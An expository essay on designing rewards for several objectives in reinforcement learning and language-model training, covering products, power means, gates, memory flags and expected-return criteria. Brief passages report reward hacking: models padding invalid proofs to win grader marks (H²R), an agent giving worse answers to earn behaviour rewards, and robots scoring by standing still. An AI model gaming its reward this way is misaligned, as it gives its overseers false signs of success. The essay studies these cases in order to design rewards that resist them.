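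Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, set a harder test, in which the reward has to put all policies in the right order. They consider orderings based on the expected returns for the separate objectives, and prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces such an ordering, then a weighted sum does too. So apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can reproduce these four rules:

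- strict priority, where the second objective only breaks ties on the first
- ranking policies by their worst objective
- counting how many objectives reach their thresholds
- maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another

The result depends on requiring the reward to rank all policies correctly. Skalse and Abate point out that if the designer only needs one particular policy to be optimal, and that policy always takes the same action in the same state, there is always a reward that makes it optimal. For example, the designer could reward the robot for every step it takes along the covered route, but would have to know already that this was the right route. Skalse and Abate prefer the stricter requirement because agents in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also needs to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

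Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences instead of policies. The reward hypothesis, which comes from the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues consider a person's preferences between gambles over histories, where a history is a record of what the agent observed and did. They prove that a Markov reward can represent those preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

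- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equal.
- Transitivity: the preferences don't go round in circles.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B still does so after mixing both with C in the same proportions.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step.

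The first four are the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions for rational choice. They guarantee that a single reward exists, but it may depend on the whole history. Adding the fifth condition makes the reward Markov.

Constraints on averages can violate independence. Suppose a designer wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that at least 40% of parcels are dry. Covered route meets the condition and Open road doesn't, so the designer prefers Covered route. Now suppose the robot tosses a coin before each trip, stays in the depot on tails and uses the chosen route on heads. It delivers 20% of parcels with Covered route and 47.5% with Open road. Open road now also meets the condition, with 55% of parcels dry because so many never leave the depot, so the designer prefers Open road. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show why no single reward can represent such a goal.

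The coin toss doesn't change which route the parcel's owner prefers, because with it Covered route yields a dry delivery on 20% of trips and Open road on 5%. A single reward can express wanting both goals on the same trip, even though it may not be able to express wanting a minimum average for each.

### The dispute over scalar reward

These results bear on a public disagreement about whether a scalar reward (a single number) is enough. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward in a rich environment. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is about whether rewards can represent every goal. However, they do assume a scalar reward, and write that it "can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They treat multi-objective learning as a special case, and argue that solving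 the general problem will also solve the special cases.

Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. Earlier researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames separately and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned to balance attack against defence, and influence against territory, without a separate reward for any of them.

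In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that weighted sums can't reach policies in the concave parts of a Pareto front, and that a single number can't represent some preferences, such as strict priority of one goal over another. They also argue that reward vectors are the more general case, since a single reward is a vector with one entry. An agent that learns about each reward separately can adapt quickly when people's priorities change, and can explain which trade-off it made.

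Vamplew and colleagues also doubt that any fixed single objective describes animals, because animals have separate drives such as hunger and thirst, and the value of food in the brain rises when the animal is hungry. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, agree that scalar reward is insufficient but reject this argument. If hunger is part of the state, a single reward can be higher for food when the animal is hungry. They think the real difficulty is that many drives involve limits. For example, an animal may need to gather food while keeping its risk of death below some limit, which is a constraint on an average, like the designer's 40% rule.

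The strongest objections from Vamplew and colleagues are therefore about weighted sums and some kinds of preference, such as strict priority. They don't show that every task with several objectives needs a reward vector. Winning at Go involves many considerations, but the rules already combine them into one result. Even when a suitable scalar reward exists, though, people may not be able to write it down. Vamplew and colleagues argue that specifying the objectives separately will typically be easier.

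The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. An agent with a reward vector still needs a utility function before it can choose. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley say the difference is whether the agent sees the separate rewards and applies this function itself, or receives a single reward to which the function has already been applied. They acknowledge that the multi-objective approach generally needs more computation and has been studied much less. They also recall Sutton telling them in 2015 that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

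### Joint success as a single reward

A defender of scalar reward can easily handle the parcel example by giving the robot a reward of 1 when it arrives with a dry parcel and 0 otherwise. This reward is the owner's utility, so it ranks the three policies as the owner does. It is also Markov, because the robot's state includes how wet the parcel is.

If the state didn't include whether the parcel had been soaked, the designer could instead use the discount factor, which Bowling and colleagues allow to differ from step to step. Setting it to 0 on the step when the parcel gets soaked, and to 1 on every other step before arrival, would cancel any later reward for delivering the soaked parcel.

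The answer works, but the reward is no longer a weighted sum of the original two. Any weighted sum gives the same average to both coin tosses from the test for coupling, but the new reward averages 0.5 for the toss between meeting both goals and meeting neither, and 0 for the toss between meeting only one goal and meeting only the other.

This is consistent with the theorem from Skalse and Abate, which covers orderings based on the two expected returns. Joint success depends on information that those returns don't contain. A designer could describe the new reward as a weighted sum of three rewards, for delivery, dryness and both together, with weights of 0, 0 and 1. But that sum is just the third reward, and the designer still has to write it by deciding how the credit for one goal depends on the other, for instance with a product or a gate.

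The single reward also has drawbacks. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley consider an agent that has to keep one objective above a threshold while maximising another. The first objective may cross the threshold and later fall back below it, so nobody can calculate the true score until the episode ends. The designer has to keep running totals outside the agent and give it no reward until then. The parcel example has a smaller version of this problem, since a parcel that is dry halfway across town may still get soaked. Adding the running totals to the state would let the agent act on them, but Roijers and colleagues warn that this can make the number of states unmanageably large.

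The single number also doesn't show which goal the robot missed, since a wet delivery and a parcel that never left the depot both score 0. If the owner later decided that a wet delivery was worth 0.3, they could use a record of both rewards, but not a record of the single one, to find which past trips should now score higher.

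## Making each reward depend on the others

A reward of 1 for a dry delivery and 0 for anything else is a coupled reward, because the credit for delivering the parcel depends on whether it is dry. If every goal is either met or missed, it makes little difference how such a reward is written, because the product of two scores that are each 0 or 1 equals the smaller of the two. The product and the smaller score can differ when scores fall between 0 and 1, as when a parcel arrives slightly damp or a response is fairly helpful.

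### Products, means and minimums

If each score runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the simplest coupled reward is the product:

$$r = r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_k$$

A score of 0 on any objective makes the whole reward 0. The product also shrinks as the number of objectives grows, so ten scores of 0.9 give only 0.35. The weighted geometric mean avoids this:

$$r = r_1^{w_1} \times r_2^{w_2} \times \dots \times r_k^{w_k}$$

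The weights are positive and add up to 1, so ten scores of 0.9 now give a combined reward of 0.9. A low score lowers the combined reward more when its objective has a larger weight.

With equal weights, the geometric mean ranks any two outcomes in the same order as the product, but it can rank policies differently when their outcomes are random. Suppose one policy scores (1, 1) half the time and (0, 0) the other half, while another always scores (0.6, 0.6). The first policy has the higher average product (0.5 versus 0.36), but the second has the higher average geometric mean (0.6 versus 0.5).

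Both the geometric mean and the ordinary average belong to a family called power means:

$$M_p = \left(\frac{r_1^p + r_2^p + \dots + r_k^p}{k}\right)^{1/p}$$

Setting $p = 1$ gives the arithmetic mean, which is a weighted sum with equal weights. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the lowest score as $p$ falls towards minus infinity.

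The table compares two outcomes, one with scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other with 0.5 on both. The last two columns give the slope of the reward at (0.9, 0.1), which is how fast the reward rises as each score improves.

| Rule | Formula for scores $a$ and $b$ | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | Slope for the 0.9 | Slope for the 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
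| Geometric mean | $\sqrt{ab}$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| Harmonic mean | $2ab/(a+b)$ | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| Minimum | $\min(a, b)$ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Product | $ab$ | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The arithmetic mean gives both outcomes the same reward, and at (0.9, 0.1) it rewards improving the weak score no more than improving the strong one. All the other rules give (0.5, 0.5) a higher reward than (0.9, 0.1) and mainly reward improving the weak score.

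The value of $p$ sets how strongly the goals are coupled. If an agent meets only one of two pass-fail goals, the power mean is $(1/2)^{1/p}$ when $p$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The result is 0.5 when $p = 1$, where the goals' values add, and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$. By the test for coupling, the goals are coupled whenever $p$ is below 1. An owner who thought meeting either goal alone was worth 0.1 could set $p$ to about 0.3.

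The minimum is the strictest rule, and it gives no credit for progress on anything except the lowest score. An outcome of (0.9, 0.1) earns the same as (0.1, 0.1). *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules for use as drugs, avoids the arithmetic mean because it leads the model to maximise one easy property at the expense of another. Its alternatives are the geometric mean and a smooth minimum, which has the general form

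$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(e^{-\beta r_1} + e^{-\beta r_2} + \dots + e^{-\beta r_k}\right)$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings it closer to the true minimum. With $\beta = 10$, it gives 0.10 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.43 for (0.5, 0.5). Unlike the true minimum, it has a slope for every score, though the slope for the 0.9 here is only about 0.0003.

### Negative scores and the choice of zero

Multiplying scores can reward the wrong behavior when some are negative. The documentation for ethicsai's *MultiObjectiveProduct*, a reward for a simulated electricity grid, gives the example of multiplying −0.9 by 0.1. The result is −0.09, which is higher than −0.9 even though both scores were very low. If the first score stays at −0.9, raising the second from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the product from −0.09 to −0.81, so the agent learns to do badly on the second objective. Two scores of −0.9 multiply to 0.81, so doing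 badly on both objectives earns a high reward. The simulator's designers fixed this by rescaling the negative score from [−1, 1] to [0, 1]. The −0.9 becomes 0.05, and the product becomes 0.005.

Even when all the scores are positive, a product's ranking depends on where zero is set. The product ranks (0.5, 0.5) above (0.9, 0.1), with values of 0.25 and 0.09. If the designer adds 0.5 to the second score in both cases, the products become 0.50 and 0.54, and the order reverses. Multiplying both second scores by ten would not change the order. With a weighted sum, adding a constant to a score doesn't affect the ranking, but changing its units can. So a designer who switches from a sum to a product no longer has to balance the units, but has to decide what counts as zero. A score of 0 should mean a result so bad that no success elsewhere could make up for it.

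### Weak signals near zero

The slope of a product with respect to one score is the product of the others, so if the parcel is certain to get soaked, the robot gains nothing by getting better at delivering it. Likewise, if the robot delivers the parcel with probability $p_1$ and independently keeps it dry with probability $p_2$, it does both with probability $p_1 p_2$. If $p_2$ is 1%, raising $p_1$ by one percentage point raises the probability of doing both by a hundredth of a percentage point.

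With the geometric mean, the slope for the strong score also approaches zero as the weak score does, but the slope for the weak score becomes very large. At (0.9, 0.0001) it is about 47, so tiny errors in measuring the weak score can change the reward substantially.

Designers often set a minimum for each score so that one bad score doesn't reduce the whole reward to zero. ByteDance does this in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that chooses which products, videos and livestreams to show shoppers. During training, the system generates a group of selections for the same shopper, and learned models score each selection on clicks, orders, sales value and the chance of a repeat purchase. The system rescales each score within the group so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, raises anything below 0.0001 to 0.0001, and takes a weighted geometric mean. With four equal weights, a selection that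 was best on three objectives and worst on the fourth would earn 0.1 instead of 0.

The rescaling has its own drawback, because it gives the lowest score in a group the minimum value even when all the group's scores are nearly equal. *OneTrans-GSR* also notes that the geometric mean guarantees neither improvement on every objective nor a Pareto-optimal result. In live tests, the system raised sales per user by 2.63% and the repurchase rate by 2.03%, but it replaced much more than the reward rule, so those gains can't be attributed to the geometric mean.

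*SCOPE-RL* (2026) uses a different method to limit how much one fault can lower the reward. It rewards a language model for useful reasoning steps and multiplies the reward by a factor $1 - \lambda r$ for each of four kinds of low-value step, where $r$ is the share of steps of that kind and $\lambda$ is below 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model whose steps were all of one low-value kind would lose half its reward for that fault. The measure of useful steps can still fall to zero, so a short response with nothing useful in it earns no reward.

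### How rare joint success is

A floor helps with graded scores, but if each goal is pass or fail, the agent may rarely see a joint success at all. Suppose a model meets each of two goals on 10% of attempts, independently. It meets both on 1%. A group of eight attempts contains at least one joint success with probability

$$1 - 0.99^8 \approx 7.7\%$$

whereas it contains a success on one given goal with probability $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. If the reward is 1 for joint success and 0 otherwise, a model training with GRPO learns nothing from the other 92.3% of groups, because every response in them scores 0. The model would need 69 attempts at the same prompt for an even chance of seeing one joint success. With a third goal of the same difficulty, only 0.8% of groups of eight would contain one.

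With the sum of the two rewards, the model can learn from about 81% of groups. That makes the sum attractive early in training, though it mostly reinforces attempts that meet only one goal. These figures assume that success on one goal is independent of success on the other. If the same attempts tended to meet both goals, joint success could be almost as common as success on one, and if the goals conflicted, it could be rarer than 1%.

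### Gates

A gate pays one reward only if another reaches a set level:

$$r = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{if } r_2 \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A gate gives the first score as the reward only if the second score reaches a pass mark $c$. With $c = 0.3$, scores of (0.9, 0.1) earn 0 and scores of (0.5, 0.5) earn 0.5. A gate suits goals where one is a precondition for the other, such as rewarding a short answer only if it is right. However, the agent has no reason to improve the second score beyond the pass mark, and a small slip below it loses the whole reward.

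Many gates also pay something for the precondition alone. Tu, Li and Wen (2026), in *H²R*, trained language models to write mathematical proofs and used another model to judge whether each proof was correct and to grade its reasoning from 1 to 5. A wrong answer earned 0. A correct one earned

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times \min(1, \text{grade}/4)$$

which is 0.7 for the lowest grade and 1 for a grade of 4 or more. The gate was there because a model can copy the statement it is supposed to prove and pad it with plausible but invalid steps. Without the gate, 34.2% of wrong answers received a grade of at least 3. With a soft gate, which allowed some reward for wrong answers, the figure was 18.7%, and with the hard gate it was zero.

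Accuracy was 45.65% with the hard gate, 41.30% with the soft gate and 39.13% with no gate. The test had only 46 problems, so the hard gate's lead over no gate is just three problems. The drop in high grades for wrong answers is better evidence than the accuracy difference that the gate worked.

If the goals are pass or fail, the designer can simply write out a reward for every combination. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) trains a model to commit to a plan that identifies any threat in a request before it answers. If the plan is well formed, the base reward is:

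| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | 2 | −2 |
| Wrong plan | −0.5 | 0 |

A model that refuses everything gives safe answers, but it gets the full reward only if it also recognises the threat. The table clearly meets the test for coupling, since a safe answer gains 4 when the plan is correct and loses 0.5 when it is wrong. But when the plan is wrong, the table gives an unsafe answer a higher reward than a safe one. *AUDITPLAN* adds a separate safety reward, which must be large enough to rank safe answers above unsafe ones.

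A gate that almost never opens brings back the rarity problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that exploited its rewards for good behaviour during training. Making those rewards proportional to correctness stopped this, because the agent could no longer get a higher reward by giving worse answers. The fix worked partly because correctness was graded with F1, which gives credit for partial matches, so the gate was often at least partly open. On a task where nearly every answer scored 0, the agent would have had nothing to learn from. The suggested remedies are to train the model on good examples first, give partial credit, or start with easier tasks.

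### Adding log-sigmoid scores

Products need scores with a meaningful zero, and many rewards for language models don't have one. A reward model is a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Only the differences between its scores mean anything. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, supply the missing zero by comparing each response with a reference response that is good enough. Their combined reward is

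$$u = \sum_i \log \sigma\left(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a person would prefer the response to the reference on that property. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the logarithm of their product. If people's judgements of the different properties are independent for a given prompt and response, $u$ is therefore the logarithm of the probability that the response is good in every respect. That is why Wang and colleagues describe the sum as a logical "and". They point out that separate reward models don't contain enough information to work out the joint probability without assuming independence.

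In their example, one response beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties, and another does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses, because the second response's very high score on one property makes up for its mediocre score on the other. After the transformation, and with a standard penalty for drifting from the starting model, training favours the balanced response by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

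The transformation also reduces the model's incentive to improve responses that are already good. Raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the response about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one. A higher reference makes the transformed reward level off later, so references serve the same purpose as weights in a sum.

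Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that had to be both helpful and harmless, comparing it with the best of nine weighted sums. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both properties. The transformed rewards won more often at every amount of drift from the starting model. They attribute the gain at low drift mainly to the "and" between the two properties. With more drift, much of the gain came from the model exploiting errors in the reward models less. Subtracting the reference is essential, because in a separate test on helpfulness alone, the log-sigmoid without it did worse than the raw reward.

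This kind of "and" would not solve the parcel example. Suppose a met goal has a probability of 0.99 and a missed one 0.01. Each logarithm then takes only two values, so adding them gives another weighted sum, and the agent would again choose Open road. It would choose Covered route if the reward were the product of the probabilities, without the logarithm. The logarithm is useful where the agent can choose among responses with graded scores, but it doesn't make an agent prefer gambles in which the successes coincide.

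### The quadrotor study

*How to Train your Quadrotor* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of multiplied rewards on real hardware. The task was to set the power of a racing drone's four motors so that it turned at the rate the pilot asked for, without jerky changes that overheat the motors. An earlier system, Neuroflight, had summed five rewards and penalties. The coefficient was 1 for reducing the tracking error, 100 for sudden changes in power, 1,000 for keeping power low while on target, and a billion for each of two penalties on pushing a motor past its limit or switching it off. Neuroflight's agents flew well in simulation, but only one of the dozens trained was controllable on the real drone.

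Mysore and colleagues replaced these with scores between 0 and 1 for accurate turning, smooth control and power close to the level needed to hover. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, after adding a small constant so that a zero in one score would not hide differences in the others. In test flights, the new agents had an average tracking error of 4.2 degrees per second, compared with 5.2 for the best Neuroflight agent and 5.0 for a conventional controller. The drone drew an average of 5.9 amps with the new agents and 22.9 with Neuroflight. Training took under 50 minutes instead of nearly nine hours, and every agent could fly the real drone.

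The new agents' tracking errors varied by more than a degree per second, so the improvement in accuracy is less convincing than the gains in power use and reliability. More importantly, the new agents differed from Neuroflight's in more than the reward. They received the drone's current rotation and their own last action as inputs, and an agent can hardly learn to avoid sudden changes in power without a record of the power it just used. They also trained on constantly changing commands that were more like a pilot's.

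A separate set of tests shows the effect of multiplying rewards more clearly. Mysore and colleagues trained agents on four standard simulated tasks with three learning algorithms, once with added rewards and once with multiplied ones. They scored every agent by both the sum and the product, which made 24 comparisons. Agents trained on the product varied less between training runs in 19 of the 24. Their average performance was better in nine of the 12 comparisons scored by the product, but in only six of the 12 scored by the sum.

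Acrobot, in which the agent swings a two-part arm upright, gives the cleanest comparison because it is the only task where both versions used exactly the same scores with no tuned weights. Agents trained on the product of the scores did better than those trained on the sum with all three algorithms, even when evaluated by the sum (649 against 463, 514 against 462, and 736 against 513). Multiplication had its worst result on Ant, a four-legged robot, where the SAC algorithm scored −138 with multiplied rewards and 1,300 with added ones. However, SAC also failed on Ant when its only reward was the rescaled score for moving forward, so multiplication may not have been the cause.

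### Fulfillment Priority Logic

Some of the same researchers later turned the idea into a small language for describing goals. El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025), in *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, score each objective from 0 to 1 and combine the scores with three operations:

- "And" is a power mean with $p$ at or below 0. Their experiments use the geometric or harmonic mean.
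- "Or" takes each score's shortfall from 1, combines the shortfalls with "and", and subtracts the result from 1. With the geometric mean, "or" gives 0.7 for (0.9, 0.1) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5).
- A priority offset $\delta$ makes a low score on a less urgent objective hurt less. When $\delta$ is positive, it changes a score $f$ to $(f + \delta)/(1 + \delta)$.

In a simulated moon landing, for example, fuel economy has an offset of 0.5, so a fuel score of 0 counts as 0.33. The agent therefore focuses on landing first and saving fuel later.

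The power mean also guarantees a minimum for every objective. If $n$ scores have a power mean of $y$, none of them can be lower than

$$\left(n(y^p - 1) + 1\right)^{1/p}$$

The guaranteed minimum for an objective is its score in the worst case, when all the other scores are 1. El Mabsout and colleagues say that with two objectives and $p = -2$, a power mean of 0.9 guarantees at least 0.38 on each, but their formula gives about 0.83. A power mean of 0.5 guarantees 0.38. The choice of rule matters most at such middling values, because an arithmetic mean of 0.9 already guarantees 0.8 on each of two objectives, while an arithmetic mean of 0.5 allows one of them to score 0.

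Their learning algorithm, Balanced Policy Gradient, learns a separate estimate of the discounted total for each objective, multiplies it by $1 - \gamma$ to bring it between 0 and 1, and applies the formula to the results instead of to the rewards at each step. The agent can therefore neglect one objective for a while if that helps it do better overall. Using totals also matters when an agent meets its goals at different steps. The method is sensitive to errors in these estimates, because the agent gives too little attention to an objective whose estimate is too high. Balanced Policy Gradient reduces these errors by also training the estimates on totals from past episodes, which cut the average error from 0.627 to 0.146 in one test.

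El Mabsout and colleagues measured how many steps of experience different algorithms needed to reach a set score on each task's standard reward. On the moon landing, their own algorithm took 20,000 steps, compared with 36,000 for CrossQ, a recent algorithm designed to learn from little data, and 128,000 for DDPG, the algorithm they built on. On Hopper, a one-legged robot that has to move forward, the figures were 27,400, 66,600 and 154,400. They acknowledge that their agents' final performance is lower after long training.

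They also trained their algorithm on Hopper with and without the logic. After 48,000 steps, the average standard reward was 2,289 with it and 750 without it. Agents without the logic often received about 1,000 by standing still, a partial success that the new formula scored at almost zero. But the standard reward gives 1 point at every step before counting any movement, and the new formula omits those points. Some of the improvement may have come from no longer rewarding agents for standing still, regardless of the combining rule.

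The method also ignores how often the agent meets all the goals in the same episode. Its formula combines estimated totals that are averages over possible futures, and any rule that combines averages has this limitation. The method therefore suits goals that people judge by their averages, such as speed and energy use, better than coupled goals that have to succeed in the same episode.

### When the rule makes little difference

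The rule for combining rewards doesn't always matter. Williams (2024), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, trained separate reward models for principles such as factuality, relevance and conciseness, and combined them in seven ways, including a weighted sum, the minimum, the median and the geometric mean. GPT-4-Turbo compared responses from small language models trained with each rule, and the differences between the rules were indistinguishable from noise. All seven rules did much better than a single overall reward model.

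Some of the principles were fairly strongly correlated, which could explain the result. If a response that scores well on one principle usually scores well on the others, few responses will have scores like (0.9, 0.1), where the rules give different results. Wang and colleagues worked with helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict, and the choice of rule did matter in their case. Before choosing a rule, a designer can score a sample of the starting model's responses on each objective and see how many are strong on one and weak on another.

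## Goals that are met at different times

Suppose the robot has to deliver two parcels, each containing half of a bed, and the owner has no use for only one half. Each parcel has its own reward, which is 1 at the step when the robot delivers it and 0 at every other step. The robot delivers one parcel at step 3 and the other at step 10. If the designer multiplies the two rewards at every step, the product is 1 × 0 at step 3, 0 × 1 at step 10 and 0 × 0 at every other step. The robot did what the owner wanted, but its return is 0, the same as if it had delivered nothing.

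The problem disappears if the designer first adds up each reward over the episode and then multiplies the totals. Without discounting,

$$\sum_t r_{1,t}\, r_{2,t} = 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \Big(\sum_t r_{1,t}\Big)\Big(\sum_t r_{2,t}\Big) = 1$$

The minimum and the geometric mean fail in the same way if the designer applies them at each step. A weighted sum avoids this failure because adding across goals first or across steps first gives the same total.

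Combining the rewards at each step is right when their combination at that moment is what matters. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car's collisions. The risk of injury rises steeply with the force of an impact, so a long series of gentle bumps doesn't carry the same risk as one violent crash. Similarly, multiplying the rewards for accuracy and smoothness at every step is reasonable for a drone that has to turn accurately and smoothly at the same time.

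### Memory flags

A simple remedy is to add a flag to the state for each goal. The flag starts at 0 and switches to 1 when the robot meets the goal, and the designer gives a reward of 1 when the last flag switches on. For the bed, that happens at step 10. A goal the robot can lose, such as keeping a parcel dry, needs a flag that starts at 1 and switches permanently to 0 if the parcel gets soaked.

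The flags must be inputs to the robot's policy as well as to the reward. Suppose the two addresses are at opposite ends of a street and the robot starts in the middle. If the policy has one fixed action for each position, the robot always turns the same way in the middle, so it can reach only one address. *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations* (Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example. With flags, being in the middle with one parcel delivered is a different state from being there with none delivered, so the robot can turn the other way. However, each flag doubles the number of states, so ten goals would multiply it by 1,024.

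### The reward earned so far

Flags record only whether the agent has met each goal. If goals can be met to different degrees, the designer can instead add the running total of each goal's reward to the state, forming an augmented state. The simplest design then gives the agent a single reward at the end of the episode, equal to the utility of the final totals.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, spread this payment over the episode. At each step they pay the change in the utility of the totals:

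$$\tilde r_t = u(R_t + r_t) - u(R_t)$$

Here $R_t$ contains the totals before step $t$, $r_t$ is the reward vector for that step, and $u$ is the utility function. Without discounting, the scalar rewards add up to the utility of the final totals if zero totals have zero utility. With the product as the utility, the robot receives 0 at step 3, when its totals go from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and 1 at step 10, when they reach (1, 1). If it had already delivered two headboards and one footboard, a second footboard would raise the product from 2 to 4 and give a reward of 2.

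Kim and colleagues prefer this to a single reward at the end because the agent gets more frequent feedback on what each action contributed. But if the goals are pass or fail and the utility is their product, the agent still gets no reward until it meets the last goal.

### Average first, or apply the utility first

Adding up the rewards over the episode still leaves open whether to apply the utility function before or after averaging over episodes. The two options have standard names. If $\mathbf{G}$ is the vector of returns from one episode, they are:

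$$\text{scalarised expected returns (SER):} \quad u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big)$$

$$\text{expected scalarised returns (ESR):} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

SER applies the utility function to the average returns, and ESR averages the utility of each episode. According to Hayes and colleagues, SER is more common in multi-objective reinforcement learning, while ESR is more common in game theory.

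The two criteria rank the options differently for the parcel that has to arrive dry. The table compares the three policies and the coin toss between Wait and Open road. It uses the product as the utility, so the ESR column also gives the rate of joint success.

| Policy | Average (delivered, dry) | SER | ESR | Joint success rates the averages allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0% |
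| Open road | (0.95, 0.10) | 0.095 | 0.10 | 5% to 10% |
| Coin toss | (0.475, 0.55) | 0.26 | 0.05 | 2.5% to 47.5% |
| Covered route | (0.40, 0.40) | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0% to 40% |

SER ranks the coin toss first and ESR ranks Covered route first.

The last column shows how little can be inferred from the averages. If the robot meets one goal with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, it meets both with probability at least $p + q - 1$ and at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$. For the coin toss, that allows anything from 2.5% to 47.5%. Joint success therefore can't be estimated well from average returns unless they are extreme. For example, if the robot met each goal on 95% of trips, it would meet both on at least 90%.

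Kim and colleagues give a similar example in which the utility is the sum of the logarithms of two returns. Choosing at random between two actions scores log 25 under SER but only log 9 under ESR, while a third action scores log 16 under both. Returns of (9, 1) and (1, 9) for the first two actions and (4, 4) for the third would produce these scores. Roijers and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which one policy's average returns are 50% higher than another's on both objectives, but its utility is zero in every episode.

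Mertens and colleagues give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. SER would suit this company, but the parcel's owner needs ESR because each trip matters by itself.

### Limits by the day, the month and the year

Sometimes more than one criterion matters in the same task. Mertens and colleagues simulated a company that assigns three workers to three tasks involving a toxic substance, over 30-day months. A worker's daily dose depends on the task and the worker's skill. The utility falls steeply when a worker's dose exceeds about 25 in a day or 400 in a month.

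An agent that applied the utility to each day separately kept the workers on the tasks that suited their skills. The most skilled worker got a dose of about 17.5 a day, which is safe for one day but comes to 525 over the month. An agent trained with ESR rotated the workers and kept all three near 400 a month, although it sometimes exceeded the daily limit. An agent trained with SER rotated the two most skilled workers to keep them under the limit but let the third exceed it.

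Each agent used a different learning algorithm, so the criterion may not explain all of the differences. Mertens and colleagues also trained an agent on the product of all three utilities, and it sacrificed the least skilled worker even more. They conclude that the task is too hard for the company to keep everyone safe. Their utilities probably contributed, because each one adds up the three workers' scores. A schedule can therefore get two-thirds of the maximum while one worker is far over the limit, and multiplying the utilities afterwards doesn't fix that.

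### Computing the best policy

Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a Bellman equation, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. The ordinary version adds the immediate reward to the value of the next state. This doesn't work for ESR with a non-linear utility, because the value of a reward depends on what the agent has already earned.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2025), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, prove that an extended version does work. The value now depends on the state $s$, the discounted reward vector earned so far $R$, and the number of steps left $t$ out of a total of $T$:

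$$V(s, R, 0) = u(R)$$

$$V(s, R, t) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\; V\big(s',\; R + \gamma^{T-t}\, r(s,a),\; t-1\big)$$

$P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each reward is added to the running total, and the utility function is applied only when no steps are left.

Their example is a taxi that starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left. At each step it can give a ride where it is or drive empty to neighbourhood B or back. It can finish with ride totals of (3, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), and if the utility is the product, only (1, 1) is worth anything. The recursion works backwards from the end:

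- With one step left, a taxi in B with totals of (1, 0) should give a ride, which brings the utility to 1.
- With two steps left, a taxi in A with totals of (1, 0) should drive to B. If it gives another ride in A, it can't reach B in time to give one there, so the utility will be 0.
- With three steps left and totals of (0, 0), the taxi should give a ride in A. If it drives to B first, it can't serve both neighbourhoods.

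The taxi is in A for its first two turns but should take a different action on each, so no policy that always takes the same action in the same neighbourhood can reach (1, 1).

Running totals can take a huge number of values, especially with discounting. Peng and colleagues' algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration, therefore rounds each total down to a multiple of some spacing $\alpha$. Its running time grows in proportion to

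$$|S|^2\, |A|\, (T/\alpha)^d$$

for $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and $d$ objectives. The guarantee is that the policy's expected utility will be within any chosen error $\epsilon$ of the best possible if $\alpha = \delta/(Td)$, where $\delta$ is a change in the totals small enough to change the utility by less than $\epsilon$. The time grows only with the square of the number of states, but exponentially with the number of objectives. With 100 steps and a spacing of 1, there are about 10,000 combinations of totals for two objectives and ten billion for five.

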